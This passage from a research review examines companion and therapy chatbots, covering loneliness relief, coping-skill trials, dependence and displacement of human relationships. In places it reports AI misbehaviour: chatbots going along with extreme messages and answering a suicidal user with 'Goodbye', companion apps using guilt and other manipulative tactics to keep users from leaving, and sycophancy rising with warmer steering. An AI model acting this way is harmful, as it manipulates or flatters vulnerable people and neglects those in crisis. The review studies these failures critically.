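A chatbot could also keep a feeling going by matching it. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots, taken from screenshots that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software scored each message for eight emotions, including anger, sadness and joy. The chatbots' tone closely followed the users' tone. After a user's first strongly emotional message, the chatbot's reply also scored higher on that emotion than chatbot replies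 usually did. Chu and colleagues see this as a tendency to escalate.

"Escalate" may be too strong a word. The test compared the replies with the chatbots' own average, so a reply could count as escalation even if it was much calmer than the message it answered. A reply to the nurse such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds heartbreaking" would probably score high on sadness, but few people would call it escalation. Overall, the chatbots' messages contained more joy and optimism and less anger and disgust than the users' messages.

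The results for harmful messages are more worrying. The chatbots went along with roughly 60 to 70% of users' extreme sexual or violent messages. When one user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, the chatbot replied "Goodbye". But people tend to post their strangest conversations, and the typical screenshot showed only five turns. The software that sorted the replies also agreed with human raters only about 61% of the time. The study documents serious failures in older companion apps, but it can't show how often a general assistant would fail the nurse today.

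### What fifteen minutes with a chatbot does for loneliness

The best-known experiments on immediate relief from chatbots measured loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues assigned online workers to spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| How they spent fifteen minutes | People | Before | After |
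|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by seven to ten points after each kind of conversation. The small drop after watching YouTube could have been due to chance, and people who did nothing became lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that only another person did as well as the chatbot. But that person was a stranger doing the same online job, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend. The groups were also too small to establish that the chatbot and the stranger were equally effective.

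In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a caring chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes every day for a week, while 362 others only reported each day how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell after every daily conversation, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, with the sharpest drop on the first day. But over the week, it declined at about the same rate in both groups. Jessie gave people some relief each day, with no sign that the benefit built up. The 2026 journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the daily drops as "momentary reductions".

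The journal version also reports that neither talking about oneself nor distraction alone explains the relief. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that the companion also relieved loneliness more than journaling did. At least part of the relief was what Zaki and Williams call response-dependent.

De Freitas and colleagues think the most important thing about a chatbot's reply is whether it makes people feel heard, meaning that someone seems to have understood them and listened with attention and respect. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. The first was warm, the second was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and the third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the warm chatbot and 2.1 with the formal assistant, and did not fall with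 the third. Users rated how heard they felt at 71, 25 and 12 respectively on a 100-point scale.

In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as how competent the chatbot seemed. But people rated how heard and how lonely they felt in the same sitting, so those who felt better for some other reason may have given Jessie more credit for listening. The experiment is stronger evidence that manner matters, because warm instructions produced about four times as much relief as formal ones given to the same model.

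People seem to feel less heard when they know the listener is an AI. Chu and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues (2024) in which people felt less understood once they knew they were dealing with an AI. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, too, loneliness fell further among people who thought the chatbot was a person. But only 37% of those told that they were talking to a human believed it, and the researchers dropped the rest from the analysis. Those who believed it were probably the people whose conversations had gone best, and they had started out lonelier, which left more room for improvement. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much less a chatbot comforts people when they know it is an AI. Some comfort remains, since people who knew still felt less lonely afterwards.

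In another trial, feeling cared for in this way had no lasting benefit for loneliness. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But on day 15, only those who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start, even though Sam had expressed more empathy than the human partners.

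The two sets of results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness minutes after a conversation, while the UBC team measured it at the end of two weeks. A conversation with Sam may distract students from what is missing in their relationships without supplying it. Ruo-Ning Li, lead author of the UBC study, suggests that people also need a chance to give support, which a chatbot can't offer. A simpler explanation is that students who texted each other for two weeks had made an acquaintance. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

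### Chatbots built to teach coping skills

Jessie and Sam mainly offered company and sympathetic listening. Developers of therapy chatbots try to add methods people can use to manage their own distress, such as identifying the thought behind a feeling and checking whether it is true. In Rimé's terms, these methods should help with recovery as well as relief.

A team at Dartmouth College tested one such chatbot, Therabot, in a trial published in 2025. The researchers recruited 210 American adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages don't subtract any change in the waiting-list group, but Psychiatric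 News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users did better than that group on all three.

According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), people used Therabot for about six hours in total and felt a bond with it similar to the one patients report with human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but he was relying on results from outside the trial, which assigned nobody to a human therapist.

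A larger trial in Israel, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), did include human therapy. It randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to twelve weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. At the end, students on the platform scored about two points lower for anxiety than either other group, on a scale from 0 to 21. Their depression scores fell about two points further than those of the waiting group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Their wellbeing also improved more than that of either other group, but the groups did not differ in symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

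The platform's advantage in anxiety was almost the same over group therapy (2.17 points) as over the waiting list (2.15). Group therapy therefore seems to have done about as much for anxiety as waiting, which makes the platform's advantage over it less impressive. The students also had more than a chatbot because, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, the platform, Kai.ai, has a human support team available at all hours and alerts it to signs of acute distress. A second paper by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), reports that the anxiety advantage remained three months later. It describes 977 students and the same three groups, so it may well draw on the same trial and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

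### What a waiting list cannot show

People often seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve without it. Researchers use a comparison group to estimate how much people would have improved anyway. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a trial of Wysa, another mental health chatbot, with 76 London patients who were waiting for National Health Service talking therapy. Average depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. If the researchers had followed only the Wysa users, they might have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement. But 30 patients dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

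Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can show whether offering the chatbot does more than making people wait for it, but not which part of the offer helped. Therabot's users got coping exercises, but also kind replies, regular attention and a reason to expect improvement. People on a waiting list know that they are missing out, and some may put off other steps because help is coming, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. To find out whether the exercises matter, researchers need to compare the therapy chatbot with one that is equally friendly but doesn't teach the exercises.

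Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, came closer to this. They assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on average, and the trial was too small to rule out a real advantage for them. ChatGPT may also be a poor example of a chatbot that comforts people without teaching them skills, since it readily suggests breathing exercises or another way to see a problem.

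Pooling many trials doesn't solve the problem if their comparison groups differ. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews often combined trials with different comparison groups. A lower symptom score at the end of a trial also doesn't show whether someone can now cope without the chatbot.

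## How relief turns into reliance and sometimes dependence

Each time the nurse feels awful after a shift, opens the chatbot and feels better within minutes, she becomes more likely to open it after the next bad shift. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, when people repeat an action because it takes away something unpleasant. People learn to take aspirin for a headache this way, and someone who is afraid of dogs also learns to keep crossing the road to avoid them.

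### The relief loop

Distress leads a person to use the chatbot, using it brings relief, and the relief makes them more likely to use it again. This loop can continue even if the relief is brief. If Rimé is right that relief can come without recovery, a purely sympathetic reply may even speed up the loop, because the nurse will soon have another reason to write. Such replies could therefore build the strongest habit even though they help her least in the long run.

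People also learn more readily from a reward that follows within seconds than from one that comes hours later. The chatbot replies within seconds, while the nurse's partner doesn't get home until six. Over time, the end of a shift, the quiet kitchen and the phone in her hand can become cues that prompt her to write to the chatbot before she thinks of doing anything else.

In one respect, a chatbot should be less habit-forming than a slot machine. Slot machines pay out unpredictably, and gamblers keep playing through long losing runs because they might win on the next spin. A chatbot comforts people nearly every time, and habits built on dependable rewards usually fade faster once the rewards stop.

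Some evidence suggests that distress leads people to use chatbots. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, people who felt less socially connected later tended to use chatbots more for social purposes. Companies can encourage further use. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, some chatbots unlock new abilities for people who use them more often, and others act as if they need a daily visit. An audit that Harvard describes found that five major companion platforms all used emotionally manipulative tactics when users were about to leave, such as making them feel guilty.

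### Wanting something more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it again. They take the distinction from Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's research on addiction. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, but wanting can sustain a habit after the pleasure fades. A gambler may feel a strong urge to play a machine she no longer enjoys, and many people feel a milder version of this when they reach for their phones.

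By her thirtieth bad morning, the nurse has read many versions of "that sounds exhausting" and has started to skim them, but she may still open the app before taking off her coat.

Fading pleasure isn't a bad sign in itself. A couple together for twenty years may be less excited than they once were but understand and support each other better. Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured whether, as the novelty wore off, people came to feel better understood and their mental health improved.

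### Five strengths of relationship-seeking in one model

To test whether a chatbot's manner can make liking and wanting diverge, the researchers needed chatbots that differed in little besides manner. Replika and ChatGPT differ in too many other ways, so the team used a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, and varied its relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour that invites a bond. This included humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

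They made the change inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers gathered about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that invited a bond with one that kept its distance. They used these to find a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes bond-inviting replies more likely when added to the model's internal state and less likely when subtracted. If *h* is the internal state at one layer of the model and *v* is the steering vector, the steered model continues its work from

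*h* + λ*v*

The trials used five doses, set by the number λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at 1 it was at its warmest and most personal, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulated tests, a request such as "act more like a tool" shifted the behavior of instructed chatbots by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the steered model steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering got stronger, and about equally coherent throughout.

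For the main trial, the researchers recruited the 2,028 UK adults whose survey answers provided the British figures on emotional use, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. They randomly assigned each person one of the five doses. They also assigned half to talk about personal matters, such as health, careers and relationships, and half to debate UK policy. Half of the participants had a chatbot with memory, meaning that it received summaries of their earlier conversations. Everyone was to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

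A second trial used the same doses, topics and memory settings with another 1,506 people. They had a single session with the chatbot and answered more questions about a month later. Few other studies have randomly assigned people to different chatbots for weeks at a time. One is a 28-day trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people.

### How liking and attachment changed over the month

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The two warmer versions scored 11 points higher than the two colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warmer chatbots fell by only 0.17 points per conversation, or about three points over the month, while ratings of the colder ones rose by slightly more than that as people got used to them. People who rate replies for training typically judge only one conversation,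 so they would have seen the 11-point advantage but not its decline.

Chatbots were most appealing at a dose of 0.5, rather than at their warmest. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil from a chatbot that displays too much emotion or claims a life it hasn't had. Participants did not find the warmer chatbots more helpful than the colder ones. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, already fairly close to the most appealing dose.

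To measure wanting, the researchers asked people at the end of each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This sadness, which they call separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with the warmer chatbots. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it, especially with the warmer versions. One would expect the opposite in a friendship that was deepening as its novelty faded.

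The topic of conversation mattered as well. The table shows how many points, on 100-point scales, each treatment added on average.

| What people reported | Warmer rather than colder chatbot | Personal rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |

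Personal topics increased people's reliance on the chatbot more than a warm manner did, although a warm manner did more to make people feel understood. The effect of personal topics on reliance grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This suggests that making a chatbot more formal would not be enough to prevent reliance. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them. A single session had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later.

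The researchers also wanted evidence that didn't depend on people describing their own feelings. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Participants earned a fixed wage, so they weren't paid more for the time a goodbye took. Still, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had just finished a single session. But participants did not say goodbye to the warmer chatbots significantly more often than to the colder ones, in part because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Almost 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

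These averages could hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to each participant's liking and wanting. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers interpret as a sign that dependency is forming. For every 23 people who had a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern. For every 11 who had personal conversations with a warmer chatbot instead of political ones with a colder chatbot, one more person showed it.

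Four weeks of conversation with a warmer chatbot did not improve people's psychosocial health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warmer chatbot, and their mood rose about 2.5 points more than with a colder one, but these mood gains shrank over the month.

After a month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. It may also reflect a benefit of debating policy, since people who did so for a month improved a little compared with those who had only one session, while people who discussed their own lives did no better or worse than the one-session group.

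### What a month of scheduled conversations can't show

The comparison between a month of daily conversations and a single session is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. People who sign up for a month may differ from those who sign up for one session. This limitation affects the finding about goodbyes and the apparent benefit of political debate, but not the comparisons between warmer and colder chatbots.

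Another limitation is that the trials, which ran in 2025, used Llama-3.1-70B, a model already much smaller than the leading systems. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then. A more capable chatbot might give advice that does improve people's lives, or it might hold their interest for longer, so it is hard to guess which way the results would change.

Relationship-seeking behaviour also came with more sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of 1.5, though the main trials did not use these extreme doses. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from users being told they are right.

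The most serious doubt is whether separation distress measures wanting. People can be sad on the last day of a holiday without craving another one, and the distress rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. A closer measure of wanting was whether people wished they could talk to the AI about their problems between sessions. Kirk and colleagues' reliance score combined answers to that question with answers about following the AI's advice, and the warmer chatbots raised the score by less than 3 points.

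This doubt also applies to the 23%. The classification depends on whether each trend line rose or fell, so it could include someone whose sadness rose by two points and whose liking fell by one. The pattern was also common with the colder chatbots, where the reported odds imply that about 21% of people showed it, compared with about 25% with the warmer ones. The 23% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of people who became dependent.

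Finally, the researchers set the schedule and paid people to keep to it, so participants couldn't start talking to the chatbot three times a night, and they didn't have to be upset for a session to begin. The trials show that a chatbot's manner and the topics people discuss can increase attachment without any measurable gain in wellbeing. But they couldn't show whether relief makes people come back more often, because participants didn't choose when to come back.

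### A year of ordinary use

Researchers usually study loss of control and harm to the rest of life with questionnaires about "problematic use". In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) used ten statements, most from an existing scale for ChatGPT. That scale covers preoccupation with the chatbot, trouble limiting its use, interference with sleep and tasks, hiding the habit from others, and turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. It follows the model of earlier scales for problematic use of the internet, smartphones and games.

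The 114 American adults in the study had taken part in a 2024 experiment. For five weeks, some used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk through personal struggles, manage stress and build an emotional connection, while others used AI as they normally would. Those who followed the programme reported growing attachment, but neither group reported more dependence. When Suh and colleagues contacted the participants again a year later, they found no significant difference between the groups in problematic use. Five weeks of talking to a chatbot about feelings evidently doesn't start a lasting cycle of relief and reliance in most people.

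People's motives were more informative. Those with stronger motives for using AI in August 2024, whether to escape problems, for company, for fun or to get things done, tended to report more problematic use in August 2025. Suh and colleagues found that using AI for emotional purposes accounted for about 60% of the link between early motives and later problems, while frequency of use accounted for 18%. Emotional use accounted for most of the link even for practical motives, such as finding information, which fits the way many users drift from practical tasks into talking about their feelings. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages emotion, which fits the smaller role of frequency.

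However, the study doesn't show that emotional use leads to problematic use. Suh and colleagues asked about motives a year earlier, but they measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so problematic use may have led people to rely on the chatbot emotionally. The two measures also overlap. One of the statements about emotional use was that people used AI "to manage my feelings", and the scale for problematic use counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a symptom. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if emotional use did no harm.

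Few participants had serious problems. Their average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only seven people scored above the midpoint, and none averaged as high as "somewhat agree". People who reported a mental health condition or were more impulsive were also more likely to drop out. The results mainly compare people who had few problems with people who had hardly any, and the path to severe dependence might look different.

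### What the scales measure

The overlap between coping and symptoms affects much of this research. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often used "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and more than half used college or university students. Dagnino and colleagues sort the research into work on compulsive use, emotional dependence, and handing over one's thinking to AI.

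A scale that mixes practical and emotional dependence can give the same score to people with very different problems. A programmer who can't finish her work during an outage may agree that she feels anxious without ChatGPT, and so may the nurse who can't settle after a shift. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales adapted from behavioural addiction may confuse the two. A measure of strong attachment can also wrongly suggest dependence, because someone may be very fond of a chatbot and still have no trouble leaving it alone.

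Researchers at Singapore Management University have published separate scales for attachment to AI and dependency on it, which could help show how often the two occur together. They tested the attachment scale in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, according to Research@SMU (2026). *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But the participants came from social media groups about companion chatbots, where devoted users are probably common.

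Even the basic question of who is at risk remains unsettled. In the studies of compulsive use that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, younger people were at greater risk, but in Suh and colleagues' sample, older participants reported more problems. Both the samples and the survey questions differed.

### Whether it is attachment or addiction

Psychologists set stricter tests for attachment and addiction than people use in everyday speech, where loving to talk to a chatbot counts as attachment and being unable to stop counts as addiction. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied these stricter tests to 12 studies of chatbots and social robots in a review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

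In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, gets from them the confidence to explore the world, and feels distress when separated from them. The nurse turns to her chatbot when distressed. She would also be drawing confidence from it if talking to it made her readier to confront her manager, and she would be showing separation distress if an outage upset her. But she could find it useful after a bad shift without doing either. For addiction, the reviewers look for use that a person can't control, that crowds out other priorities, or that continues despite conflict and real harm.

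Impram and colleagues conclude that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide range of involvement rather than a single path from fondness to disorder.

Others think the stronger terms already fit. *Human-AI attachment* cites evidence that some AI applications, including Replika, evoke attachment behaviours similar to those in human relationships. Some users have grieved when companion apps changed or shut down, according to studies reviewed in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose applying the framework of behavioural addiction to intensive chatbot use. They point to clinical observations that such use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute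 to psychotic symptoms.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Some users can show intense separation distress even if researchers haven't demonstrated all four features of attachment in the same people. Psychotic symptoms are a grave harm, but they don't establish addiction, since a conversation could reinforce a delusion even in someone who could easily have stopped talking. The review's negative conclusion is also limited because it rests on 12 studies, some of which concern robots, and because its authors lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set. The review is better evidence that there is little research on chatbot addiction than that such addiction doesn't exist.

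Kirk and colleagues don't claim to have found addiction. They note that in severe dependence, people keep pursuing something that damages their health or livelihood, whereas their participants on average got neither better nor worse. They think it's more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities.

The label still has practical consequences. If doctors call ordinary coping an addiction, people may feel ashamed of something that helps them. But people who can't stop may struggle to get help if doctors dismiss the idea of addiction altogether. Asking the nurse whether she has lost sleep because of the chatbot, or has tried to cut down and failed, would be more useful than choosing a label. She could get help with either problem before psychologists agree on what to call it.

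### What a company can see in its logs

Companies can look for signs of dependence in far more people than any trial could recruit. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

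OpenAI's estimate is far below the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' trial and the roughly 6% of Suh and colleagues' participants who scored above the midpoint for problematic use. These numbers measure different things. The trial counted even small changes in feeling, while Suh and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people about their habits. OpenAI's estimate depends on what people reveal in their messages during one week, so it would miss someone whose attachment showed only in other weeks.

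Because heightened attachment is rare, small errors in the software that detects it could also change the estimate a good deal. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users are heavily attached. Software that recognised 80% of them would find 1,200. If it also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, it would add about 1,000, and the company would report 0.22% instead of 0.15%. Nearly half of the users the software flagged would not be heavily attached.

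A classifier designed to detect attachment can also miss dependence that involves little affection. The nurse would never tell her chatbot that she loves it. Her messages would be about patients, rotas and her manager, and they might look much the same whether she then slept well that day or gave up her sleep to write them. She probably wouldn't mention the dinner she had cancelled to keep talking. If she panicked during an outage, the company would have no message from her about it until the service was working again.

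## Whether chatbot support displaces human ties

A dinner cancelled to keep talking to a chatbot is a plain case of displacement, in which chatbot use replaces human contact, or the wish or skill for it. Other cases would be harder to notice. The nurse might go to every dinner but never mention work, because she has already told the chatbot about it. Displacement could come about in at least four ways:

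- Time with a chatbot may be time a person would otherwise have spent with people.
- Her preferences may change, so that she confides in the chatbot even when a friend is free to listen.
- She may get less practice in handling friction, such as disagreement or a friend's bad mood.
- Relief may remove the push to seek company, because she no longer feels the loneliness that would have made her ring someone.

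A chatbot could also strengthen a user's ties to other people. She might use it to rehearse a hard conversation with her manager, or to calm down before her partner gets home.

Experiments have tested some of these routes more than others. People who gave up AI for two weeks had more contact with others, and people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT for a month became more inclined to confide in AI. The evidence for lost practice is much weaker and consists mainly of interviews and argument. The most relevant experiment on the push to seek company found, if anything, the opposite of what displacement would predict.

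### Time with a chatbot and time with people

An hour with a chatbot displaces human contact only if the person would otherwise have spent it with someone. If a night-shift nurse uses a chatbot at eight in the morning, while her partner and friends are at work, she mostly loses sleep. The same hour on a Saturday evening might replace time with her partner. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from usage records alone, so they also have to ask people how much time they spend with others.

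MIT and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned a type of conversation. Some people got a daily prompt about personal matters, some got one about something impersonal, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. The main outcomes were loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

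The researchers found no significant differences between the conditions on these outcomes. Across the whole sample, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused either change.

People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer did worse on all four outcomes. They were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. But the researchers set only the five-minute minimum, and participants decided how far to exceed it. Someone whose closest friend had just moved away would have had more time for ChatGPT and more reason to use it, and would probably have been lonelier anyway. The associations were also small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06.

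*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks with a control group of 319. Loneliness fell more among those who gave up AI, and they interacted more with other people. Participants reported their social contact every day, so the result doesn't depend on what they remembered two weeks later.

This is the most direct evidence that AI use replaces some human contact, but it isn't specific to emotional support. Participants gave up AI altogether, and many people use it mainly for work. A man who can't ask ChatGPT why his spreadsheet is broken may ask a colleague instead, and the two may end up having lunch. He has gained some company, but he wasn't using ChatGPT for comfort. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have made plans to fill the time.

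The estimate for loneliness is also imprecise. The coefficient was −0.099 (p = 0.028), which implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost twice as large as the estimate or close to zero.

For longer periods, the evidence is correlational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, confided in them more, or used them more for company spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Once the researchers accounted for in-person time, the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant.

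Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensely spent less time with others, as one would expect if chatbots harmed people by keeping them from company. The link was modest: someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Chatbot use and in-person time were also measured in the same survey, so it is unclear which came first. People may have turned to Character.AI because they had few chances to see others. Almost two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, which could have skewed the results in either direction.

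People began talking less before chatbots were any good at conversation, so the general decline in conversation isn't good evidence against chatbots either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis by the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year. Pfeifer suspects that typing replaced some of this speech, as text messages took over from phone calls.

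### Whom people would rather confide in

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial also said, at the start and the end, whether they would rather discuss personal problems with a person or an AI. Shi and colleagues analysed how the answers changed over the month.

| Assigned topics | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fell 10.3% | Rose 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Fell 5.4% | Rose 9.5% |
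| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

They explain the shift as path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later ones more likely. Many people expect little sympathy from a chatbot and are pleasantly surprised. The nurse may have expected a stock phrase and received a reply that addressed the two hours between four and six. She then thinks better of the chatbot, and after the next bad shift she compares it with a partner who may be tired or distracted. Each good experience with the chatbot makes going back to her partner seem like more effort.

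The same thing happens between people. Someone who gets a warm response from one colleague tends to go back to that colleague and confide less in others. But the colleague may become a friend and later want advice about her divorce. Shi and colleagues also expect the pull toward AI to be stronger, because a chatbot is available at any hour and reliably kind.

The researchers assigned topics at random, so the difference between the personal and non-personal groups is causal evidence that what people discuss with a chatbot changes whom they say they would confide in. Time spent with ChatGPT can't explain the difference by itself, because the non-personal group used it too. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, personal topics also made people more interested in AI companionship.

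Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do, so a change in preference doesn't establish a loss of contact. In the 28-day trial, which offers a partial check, the change in preference did not bring a detectable loss of contact. Preferences moved most among people who discussed personal matters, but the amount of socialising didn't differ significantly between the topic groups.

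Four weeks may have been too short for people's contact with others to change. A general measure of socialising could also miss a change in what people talk about. To detect that, a survey would have to ask more specific questions, such as whom people told about their last bad night.

People can also think better of AI without thinking much worse of other people. Preference for AI rose nearly as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, but preference for humans fell only about half as much. A question that pits humans against AI also does not capture sensible use of both, such as asking a chatbot about an embarrassing rash and a sister about a failing marriage.

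There is less evidence about actual choices. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 2025 survey of US teenagers in which about a third said they had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation. That is closer to displacement than a stated preference is, although doing it once, perhaps as an experiment, is different from doing it habitually. By contrast, Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment in which people who talked to chatbots about their lives reported that they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

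Users often describe chatbots as an addition to their relationships. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users named something their companion provided that people could not provide consistently, such as a conversation without social masks. ChatGPT users valued its patience and the chance to admit professional weaknesses without risking strain on a relationship with a person. These accounts deserve some weight, because users know what their friends did and didn't give them. But people aren't always good at noticing gradual changes in themselves, and someone used to a chatbot that is always patient may come to see friends as less patient.

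### Practice with friction

This possible change in expectations is central to the worry about lost practice. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that conversation partners that are always available and ask little of people change what people expect from interaction. A friend who takes a day to reply, or who thinks the nurse was unfair to her manager, may then seem like a bad friend.

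*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, suggests that chatbots can encourage reassurance-seeking and replace people when instant affirmation becomes easier than tolerating disagreement or asking someone for help. The worry is plausible for teenagers, who are still learning how to fall out with a friend and make up again. However, a study of overreliance can't show how many teenagers handle disagreement worse because of a chatbot. Some may have turned to chatbots because they already found disagreement hard.

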